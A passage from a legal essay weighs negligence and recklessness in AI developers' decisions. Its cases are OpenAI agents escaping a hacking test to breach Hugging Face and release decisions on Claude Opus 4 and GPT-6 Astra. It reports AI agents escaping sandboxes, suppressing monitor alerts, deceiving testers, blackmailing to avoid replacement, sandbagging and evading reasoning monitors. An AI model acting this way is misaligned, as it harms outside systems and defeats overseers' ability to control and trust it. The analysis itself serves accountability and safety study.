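According to a longer version, DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, the executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures. If this is accurate, the executives read the warning and rejected it, so "ignored" may be the wrong word. The emails would then be better evidence than Robbie Miller's message at Uber, because nobody has shown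 that Uber's executives read his message before the crash.

The warning was also fairly specific. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many of its models, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the attack. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the versions available in July might not have done as well.

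The emails do not prove that executives foresaw an attack on another company. A firm with poor monitoring may not notice when something goes wrong, but the executives may still have believed that the closed environment would contain the agents. The full messages might show whether employees had mentioned the danger of such an attack.

DT Next reports that, according to employees, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and Sam Altman was not closely involved. This doesn't mean that Brockman or Stuckey received the emails or approved the restart on 7 July. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them.

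### Letting the test run on 27 June

The on-call staff investigated the 27 June alert, which was genuine, and traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. They learned that agents were communicating in a way nobody had intended and were using an internal service to reach other parts of the network. Stopping the test would have been a small burden compared with a serious breach, and OpenAI's report mentions no other precaution that day. A prosecutor could argue that the staff saw a real danger and let it continue.

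The staff were reckless, though, only if they were aware of a substantial risk of harm to somebody outside OpenAI. Models taking a hacking test will set off hacking alarms, most of which may be harmless. The activity the staff traced was inside OpenAI's own network, and they may not have heard about the internet access in May. If they believed the agents could not get out, they were in much the same position as the managers of the Texas refinery, who trusted a valve.

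Negligence would be much easier to prove than recklessness. Suppose, using invented figures, that pausing the test would have cost $100,000 in lost time and idle computers, and that a break-in at another company would cost $20 million. Under the Hand formula, failing to pause would be negligent if the pause had more than a 1 in 200 chance of preventing a break-in. A sensible person could well have put the risk above that without thinking a break-in likely.

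On the public evidence, the response to the 27 June alert looks negligent, and the company seems more at fault than the on-call staff. OpenAI had not made sure that the people answering the alert knew what another team had seen a month earlier. It has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If that rule had covered the June alert, the test would have stopped.

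Lawyers commonly advise companies to record why they accepted or rejected a safeguard, and that advice applies to this decision. If staff wrote a note on 27 June that they had checked the environment's outer defences and found them sound, it would be good evidence against recklessness and might even defeat a claim of negligence. If they wrote that they feared an escape, the note would hurt the company, as the 1971 cost report hurt Ford. Without a note, a jury would have to rely on what people remembered after the attack, when they had good reason to remember being confident.

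### Restarting the tests on 7 July

By 7 July the leaders responsible knew that agents had taken control of an internal service, so they could no longer dismiss the agents' behaviour as normal for a hacking test.

But OpenAI had also taken the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it had found and told the software's maker about the flaw. The agents later got out through a different flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about. OpenAI's leaders could rely on *People v. Reagan* and *Farmer*, which both favour people who act to avert a known danger. If they sincerely thought they had fixed the problem, they did not consciously disregard it.

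A prosecutor would reply that they had fixed the environment but not the models. ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, so fixing the known flaws was no reason to expect the agents to stop looking for more. OpenAI resumed the tests within two days, still without the monitors it used elsewhere. A leader who realised that another escape was likely and approved the restart anyway would be in the situation that *Reagan* leaves unclear.

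The leaders' view of the risk of another escape would have depended on which incidents they knew about. An agent first tried to get round the controls on 8 May, 60 days before the restart. Agents then succeeded in two important breaches, reaching the internet in late May and taking administrator control in late June. If such breaches happen at a steady rate, two in 60 days imply about a 21% chance of another within a week. A leader who knew only about the June breach would have put the chance at about 11%, or about half as high. These estimates are very rough, because they come from one or two events and ignore both the repairs and the models' growing skill. They also measure the chance of another breach of OpenAI's controls, which might not harm any outsider.

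Some critics think the leaders must have known more. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the blogger thezvi claimed in July, before OpenAI published its report, that OpenAI knew the model regularly escaped its test environments. The claim matters legally only if the people who approved the restart also knew about the escapes.

The restart was closer to recklessness than the June decision was. It was deliberate, the people involved were probably more senior, and they had better evidence of what the models could do. But the repairs are a serious defense, and nothing published so far shows that those people expected another escape. Negligence is the safer conclusion unless their messages show that they expected one.

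### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources.

"Ignored" and "missed" describe different kinds of fault. A person can ignore a sign only after seeing it, so "ignored" suggests recklessness if the person also understood the sign, while "missed" suggests negligence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* uses a similar pair, saying that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" the warnings.

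The state has a practical reason not to choose yet. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information and a few dozen redacted communications, which would reveal little about what the on-call staff or leaders thought. Axios reports that Alabama has also issued a subpoena and that other states have asked OpenAI to preserve documents.

The rest of the complaint also mixes the language of negligence and recklessness. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which is the language of negligence, since a danger can be foreseeable to a reasonable person even if nobody foresaw it. But it also alleges that OpenAI continued "in the face of evidence" that its safeguards were insufficient, which sounds more like recklessness. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a further accusation of "disregard for public safety".

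The allegation that OpenAI was "knowingly developing" models without adequate safeguards does not by itself show that it was reckless. OpenAI agrees that it switched off safeguards for these tests, and says it had to in order to find out what the models could do. A lift maker that removes the emergency catch to test a brake also does so knowingly, but whether it is reckless depends on whether it thinks somebody might be in the lift.

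In its complaint, the state says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, but OpenAI reported that its own alert on 19 July started the investigation and that it then approached Hugging Face. OpenAI's account does little to excuse it for not noticing the attack while it was happening.

The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents during tests more than 80 times. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In one, in June 2026, models reached non-public data through Australian government websites. To use any of these incidents as proof of what OpenAI knew on 7 July, the state would have to show when OpenAI discovered it, which may have been long after it happened.

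### Does the state have to prove recklessness?

Neither of California's claims requires recklessness. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To show that a practice was fraudulent, the state usually has to prove only that the public was likely to be misled, not that the company intended to deceive anyone or was even careless. If OpenAI assured people that its tests were secure when they were not, it could lose even if the executives who approved the statement believed it.

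"Unlawful" practices are an exception, because the state then relies on a breach of another law and has to prove whatever that law requires. Under California's main computer-crime statute, for example, it would generally have to prove that someone knowingly gained access without permission.

Fault can still affect how much OpenAI pays. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and the judge may consider how wilful the misconduct was when setting the total. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would owe at most $400,000 between them, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If the court instead counted one violation for each person who saw a misleading statement, a million readers could bring the maximum to $5 billion. The state is also seeking any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct.

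The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This comparison resembles the question of whether a risk is unjustifiable, but it does not depend on what the defendant was thinking.

Negligence can be enough for a nuisance claim, and a defendant may be liable for abnormally dangerous activities without any fault. OpenAI could argue that the state must prove it knew of the danger, citing a 2017 decision in which a California appeal court held paint companies liable for lead in people's homes. They were liable only because they had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was hazardous. But those companies sold a product that other people used, whereas OpenAI was running the tests itself.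 The state therefore has a good argument that OpenAI would be liable even if it only "missed" the warning signs.

Timing matters less in a nuisance claim than in a criminal case, because a nuisance claim is mainly meant to stop a continuing danger. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. The disclosure doesn't show what anyone knew in July, but it could help persuade a judge that OpenAI's tests are still unsafe.

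Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Under *T.J. Hooper*, the fact that a problem is common across an industry is not a complete defence to negligence. Pusateri also said that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. Because the safeguards were strengthened later, they are a better answer to the request for an injunction than to the accusation about July. When International Business Times UK reported on the suit in November, no court had ruled on either claim.

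### Whose intention to break in?

One provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(5)(B), seems at first to fit this incident. It makes it a federal crime to intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation and recklessly cause damage as a result. A first offence can carry up to five years in prison if, for example, the losses reach $5,000. Almost any computer connected to the internet is "protected", and "damage" includes impairing the integrity of a system or its data.

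Recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access has to be intentional, and it is hard to say whose intention that could be.

OpenAI's blog post quotes one agent reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" before going on with the attack. That would be excellent evidence of intent if it came from a human hacker, but the statute applies to people and legal entities such as companies, and an AI model is neither. A prosecutor also can't easily attribute the model's intention to OpenAI. Vicarious liability covers employees and others who act for a company, but American law has traditionally treated software as a tool, even if engineers call it an agent.

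OpenAI's staff certainly meant the agents to attack computers, but only those that OpenAI had set up as targets for the test. In 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that spread across the early internet. It copied itself much faster than he expected and crashed many machines. A federal appeal court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to enter other people's computers, even though he had not meant to damage them. By contrast, nobody has suggested that OpenAI's staff wanted their agents to enter Hugging Face's computers.

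A prosecutor might argue that a person in effect intended the break-in if they saw agents reach the internet in May, expected them to break into other companies' systems and kept the test going. The prosecutor would have to prove that the person thought a break-in was practically certain, and the argument might fail even then. In 1986 Congress changed the required mental state for unauthorised access from "knowingly" to "intentionally", partly to exclude people who stray into a computer by mistake or through carelessness. A leader who restarted the tests on 7 July knowing there was a one in five chance of another escape might well be reckless, but would not be guilty under this provision.

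### A possible gap in British law

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar limit. Section 3 makes it a crime to do an unauthorised act to a computer while being reckless about whether it will impair the computer's operation, but only if the accused knows at the time that the act is unauthorised. "Doing" an act includes causing it, so the offence covers a person who sends out an attacking program. A separate offence for attacks that cause or risk serious damage, such as harm to the economy or the environment, also requires this knowledge.

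If a British developer knew that its agents might break into another company's computers and ran them anyway, it would be reckless about the break-in itself, but neither offence seems to cover that recklessness. A court might interpret "knows" broadly enough to include wilful blindness, but that would not cover a manager who openly recognised the risk and took it.

The law of criminal damage would not fill the gap either. Recklessness is enough for that offence, under the test in *R v G*, but changing the contents of a computer does not count as damage unless it physically impairs the machine. If an escaped agent shut down a hospital's systems and a patient died, prosecutors could consider corporate manslaughter, which requires a gross breach of a duty of care but does not require an intention to break into anything. If the agent only wiped the hospital's records, prosecutors might be unable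 to charge anyone.

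## Releasing a model after alignment tests raise concerns

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test at OpenAI. Releasing a model exposes the public to it, but by then the developer has usually run alignment evaluations, which test whether the model acts as its developers intend. A bad result is a warning before any customer can be hurt, and managers have to decide what to do about it.

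Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made three decisions about whether to release a model after alignment tests raised concerns. Anthropic changed one model and released it. OpenAI released one model with extra monitoring and shelved another.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released the AI model Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It had earlier given a snapshot, a version saved partway through training, to Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the snapshot tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but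 it still advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even internally.

Anthropic's staff had seen much the same behaviour and traced most of it to the snapshot being too willing to obey harmful system prompts. System prompts are the standing instructions that a business gives a model before customers use it. When one told an early version to act as a shopping assistant for illegal markets, the model searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only training data that dealt with harmful system prompts. It restored the data and made several other changes, and reports that the final model very rarely behaves this way.

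Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final version. It relied on its own audits, which used similar scenarios, and concluded that the model was now "roughly in line with other deployed models". But in another of its tests, Anthropic gave the model fictional information that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs, although the scenario left it no other way to avoid replacement. Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards than its predecessors had, but those safeguards mainly concerned biological weapons.

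Anthropic's best legal answer to Apollo's warning is that it never released the version Apollo tested. Stockton Rush could have said the same about the Titan's first hull, but the argument is better here because Anthropic had found a cause and had evidence that the repair worked. But a lift maker that repairs a faulty brake would normally repeat the test the brake failed. Skipping the retest might be careless, but it isn't reckless if the managers had good reason to think the problem was fixed. A court would also ask who heard Apollo's advice. Anthropic's reports on weapons, hacking and autonomy went to its chief executive and board, and Apollo's advice would be stronger evidence if it had gone to them too.

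### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, about seven weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In the company's own tests, Astra behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a very difficult hacking test with a honeypot, a system outside the assignment from which a model could steal the answer. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In simulated versions of 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given its coding agent, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73.

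But OpenAI had also found that Astra was harder to monitor. Astra had more control than Sol over the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and was less likely to reveal anything incriminating there. If OpenAI told it to underperform on a test, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI's monitor for the released model reads its reasoning and actions together. OpenAI admits in the card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, that this kind of monitoring also works significantly less well on Astra than on Sol.

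OpenAI also had outside results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge, for example by creating fake identities to get malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out the internet more clearly, Astra attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs.

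Apollo tested Astra for three days. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning identified the situation as a test in 41% of runs at one setting and 51% at a higher setting. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

The card's change log doesn't record AISI's results as a later addition, so OpenAI apparently had them at launch. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises the launch announcement for leaving them out. On 28 September AISI published a comparison in which Astra attacked in this way more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This counts against OpenAI's claim that Astra was better at staying within its authorised task.

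OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives the company's reasons for releasing Astra. Most of the evidence that Astra could evade monitoring came from tests in which OpenAI had told it to, and overall Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools, and planned to limit the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers at first.

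Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he was "very worried" that Astra was deliberately doing badly on safety tasks it disliked. OpenAI concedes in its card that it would probably not catch a model that did this covertly. If Williams told his managers before the launch, they had a specific objection from someone with relevant expertise.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

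Also on 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on both evaluations.

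Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes used outside tools even when that could be unsafe. It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks, which may be part of the same problem, since an agent that persists despite obstacles may also ignore limits. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI plans to investigate the cause and train the same base model further, so it has no corrected version to retest yet.

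A company that withholds a model cannot be reckless towards customers who never use it, though it can still endanger outsiders by running the model itself. The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 could help someone suing over the earlier Astra, because it proves that OpenAI was able to stop a launch over alignment. OpenAI would reply that Astra had improved on its predecessor, Sol, while GPT-6.1 had got worse. That distinction is fair, but Sol had helped to break into another company, so improving on it is a low standard.

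### From a test result to a risk

None of these findings measures how much harm a model would do in ordinary use. In an invented example, a model exceeds its authorised task in 1 of 200 test runs. The tests are meant to provoke misbehaviour, so the developer assumes this will happen 100 times less often in use, or in 1 of 20,000 tasks. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it would exceed its authorised task 50 times a day. A monitor that stops 98% of these events would let through an average of one a day.

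A court could call the managers reckless only if it found that they were *aware* of the risk. If they read the report, they knew the measured rate of 1 in 200, but it is only an assumption that the fault is 100 times rarer in use than in the tests. In AISI's tests of Astra, clearer instructions alone made the attacks 30 times rarer, so a fault's frequency can depend heavily on details of the task. If the fault is only ten times rarer in use, ten events a day get through. Managers who realised that nobody had checked the assumption, and that the true figure could well be much worse, might be aware of a substantial risk on Treiman's view.

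Whether the risk is *substantial* depends on how much harm an event does. Each task has only a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an event that gets through, but the managers are deciding about the whole release, and over a week it is more than 99.9% likely that at least one will. It is a nuisance if the model claims to have checked some code when it hasn't. But suppose one unstopped event in 10,000 kills somebody, perhaps by disabling a hospital's computers. The model would then cause a death about every 27 years with the monitor, but every 200 days without it, which is the same rate as the faulty lifts.

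Whether the risk is *unjustifiable* depends partly on the cost of waiting. Suppose instead that one unstopped event in 1,000 is a break-in at another company that costs $20 million. The developer could fix the fault by delaying the release for 30 days, at a cost of $5 million. If it releases now and fixes the model 30 days later, these are the expected losses in the meantime:

| Share of events the monitor stops | Events that get through each day | Expected break-ins in 30 days | Expected loss |
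|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1 | 0.03 | $0.6 million |
| 90% | 5 | 0.15 | $3 million |
| 50% | 25 | 0.75 | $15 million |
| None | 50 | 1.5 | $30 million |

Under the Hand formula, releasing the model is reasonable if the monitor stops more than about 83% of events. If the delay would cost $50 million, releasing the model would be reasonable even without a monitor.

Delaying a release might also cause harm if customers would spend the month using an older model with twice as many events. OpenAI could make this argument for releasing Astra rather than leaving customers on Sol. But Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability, so its failures, though rarer, might be worse.

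The managers in the example installed a monitor, so they did not simply *disregard* the risk. As at the Texas refinery, how far a precaution helps them depends largely on whether they believed it worked. Suppose they are 90% sure that the monitor stops 98% of events, but think there is a 10% chance that it stops only half. The expected number getting through is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25, or 3.4 a day, more than triple what it would be if they were certain of the 98% figure. Releasing the model is still reasonable on these figures, since the expected loss is about $2 million, but it would be unreasonable if each break-in cost $60 million.

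Last, the decision must be a *gross deviation*. Releasing the model with a well-tested monitor would not be one. If the monitor stopped only half the events, the expected loss would be three times the cost of waiting, which is enough for negligence, but a jury might not consider the deviation gross. Leaving the monitor off to save $50,000 in running costs would be far worse, because the monitor would prevent about $29 million in expected losses. Managers who understood that and still left it off would have little defence.

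### If most alarms are false

Alignment tests are often artificial. In most of its tests of the Opus 4 snapshot, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and some tests were set at companies with names like "SocialMedia Co." The most severe category in OpenAI's monitoring has been triggered only by mistake or in tests of the monitor itself. Managers who have seen many false alarms may sincerely believe the next one is false too.

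A firm could be right that an alarm is probably false and still face a substantial risk. Suppose 1 in 10 new models has a dangerous fault, and a test raises an alarm for 90% of the dangerous models and 30% of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, 9 dangerous ones and 27 safe ones would set off the alarm. Three-quarters of the alarms would be false, but a model that set one off would still have a 25% chance of being dangerous.

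If the model passed a second, independent test of the same quality, the chance that it was dangerous would fall to about 4.5%, and if it failed again, the chance would rise to 50%. A high rate of false alarms is therefore a good reason to test again, but not to ignore the alarm. This makes the lack of a retest the weakest part of Anthropic's position on Opus 4. Anthropic's own audits partly served the same purpose, but a retest by Apollo would have been more independent.

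### If the model knows it is in a test

A model that recognises a test may behave well only while someone is checking, so a good result is weaker evidence. OpenAI tried to account for this in its simulation of employees' tasks by excluding cases where the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, which were 9.6% of Astra's and 2.8% of Sol's. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, which is decent evidence that it really had improved. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and OpenAI had found that Astra was unusually good at controlling what it wrote.

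A bad test result may also be weaker evidence of real-world danger than it seems. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If it attacked only when it had correctly identified the targets as fake, it would be less dangerous to real companies. But in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly identified parts of their environment as simulated before going outside their assignments. OpenAI also had evidence from outside simulations. It reported that investigators had identified 19 events, two of them involving Sol, in an earlier AISI exercise with live internet access.

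Managers who dismiss a failed test because the model recognised it as a test should be just as sceptical when the model passes.

### If every developer publishes bad news

Every detailed system card lists things that worry the developer, so awareness of some risk should not be enough for recklessness. Otherwise, every company that tested its models and released them would be reckless, while a company that tested nothing would look innocent. When Anthropic published its full report on Opus 4, Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had recently been criticized for late or missing system cards. Anthropic's openness should not leave it in a worse legal position than a developer that published nothing.

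This objection is right about awareness, but recklessness requires more. The main evidence for telling a careful firm from a reckless one is how it responded to a particular finding and whether anyone checked that the response worked. OpenAI's testers could say only that its sycophantic update felt slightly off, while the findings about all three of these models were much more specific.

On the public evidence, none of the three decisions looks reckless. Astra's release comes closest, because OpenAI knew that monitoring, one of its main precautions, worked less well on this model. But OpenAI also had evidence that Astra was better behaved than Sol, and it restricted the most dangerous abilities. AISI's later comparison weakens that evidence. Because OpenAI can withdraw a model at any time, a court could judge its decision to keep offering Astra after 28 September by what OpenAI knew then.

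### Do general warnings of catastrophe prove awareness?

On 12 November 2026, four days before California sued OpenAI, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. They want a judge to ban the companies from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than their best current one (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies heavily on executives' own words. In 2015 Sam Altman said AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Two days before the suit, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs allege that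 the companies "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems".

These statements alone don't prove that anyone was aware of a specific danger in a specific model. Altman made his remark 11 years before Astra's release, and Amodei was talking about the future of AI in general. Their warnings resemble U-Haul's general knowledge that old brakes fail, which was not enough to establish gross negligence.

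The plaintiffs can answer that the harm here is far worse than that of a runaway truck. Suppose an executive believes the 25% figure and thinks the danger is spread evenly over the next 100 major releases. Each release then has about a 1 in 350 chance of causing the catastrophe. If the catastrophe could kill millions of people, that is a substantial risk on the view that the threshold falls as the harm gets worse. But the executive's estimate for the whole industry doesn't show what he thought about one release. He might think that most of the danger comes from later models or less careful competitors, or even that his own company's releases reduce it.

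An executive's general warnings about AI are more useful as evidence alongside a specific test result. An executive who has often said that AI may escape human control can hardly claim that he didn't see why it mattered when a model evaded its monitors. The warnings also make it harder to justify skipping a cheap precaution. But if a court treated the warnings alone as proof of recklessness, executives would learn to keep quiet, much as companies have learned not to write down risks.

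The incidents in the complaint are better evidence than the quotations. The plaintiffs say that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database without authorisation and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. A company that knows its own model has done such things is aware of a more specific risk, at least from the time it learns of them.

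Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs, called the companies' practices "reckless" in a press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. But the groups, like California's attorney general, are suing over unfair business practices, and such claims usually don't require proof of recklessness. They also cite a California law that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously, though that law doesn't establish what the developer knew.

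The order the nonprofit groups want would not depend on test results either, since it would ban a more capable model even if the model passed every alignment evaluation. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that when the groups sued, Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond.

### Safety policies, whistleblowers and audits

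New state laws could give courts better evidence than executives' speeches. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect a year later, has similar requirements.

A court can compare a release decision with the company's own policy. If the company has promised not to release a model that fails a certain test, managers who release one anyway will struggle to say they saw nothing wrong. Breaking the policy does not automatically make them negligent, because a company may promise more than reasonable care requires. Following it isn't a complete defence either, especially as companies write these policies themselves. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute that Anthropic,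 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development in some circumstances. A company can lower its own standard this way, but the old and new versions of the policy will show when it did so, and internal messages may show why.

SB 53 also requires developers to tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. KQED reports that this covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI therefore did not have to report the attack under this law. The law also would not normally require a report when a model merely deceives its testers. Developers usually publish a system card only when they release a model, so the public knows less about the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back, than about tests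 of the two models that went on sale.

Whistleblower channels could help prove who knew what. SB 53 protects employees who assess the most serious risks and requires large developers to let them report dangers anonymously. The company must also share those reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter. Under such a system, Robbie Miller's warning at Uber would have left a dated record, and executives could not easily have denied seeing it. But a quarterly report may reach directors after the release, and an anonymous warning can be hard to judge without knowing the author's expertise.

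Outside audits, the subject of Illinois's SB 315, could show whether a company follows its policy. An auditor might have asked Anthropic why it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final version of Opus 4. If an auditor raises a gap like this and managers read the criticism before the release but ignore it, it is evidence that they knew about the gap. A favourable audit would help them, but only for the version and risks the auditor examined.

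A court could also treat the AI system's safety design as evidence of whether the people behind it took proper care, as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose in *Operational Agency*. A missing safeguard could help to prove negligence because it is visible in the design regardless of what anyone was thinking, but it would not prove recklessness by itself.
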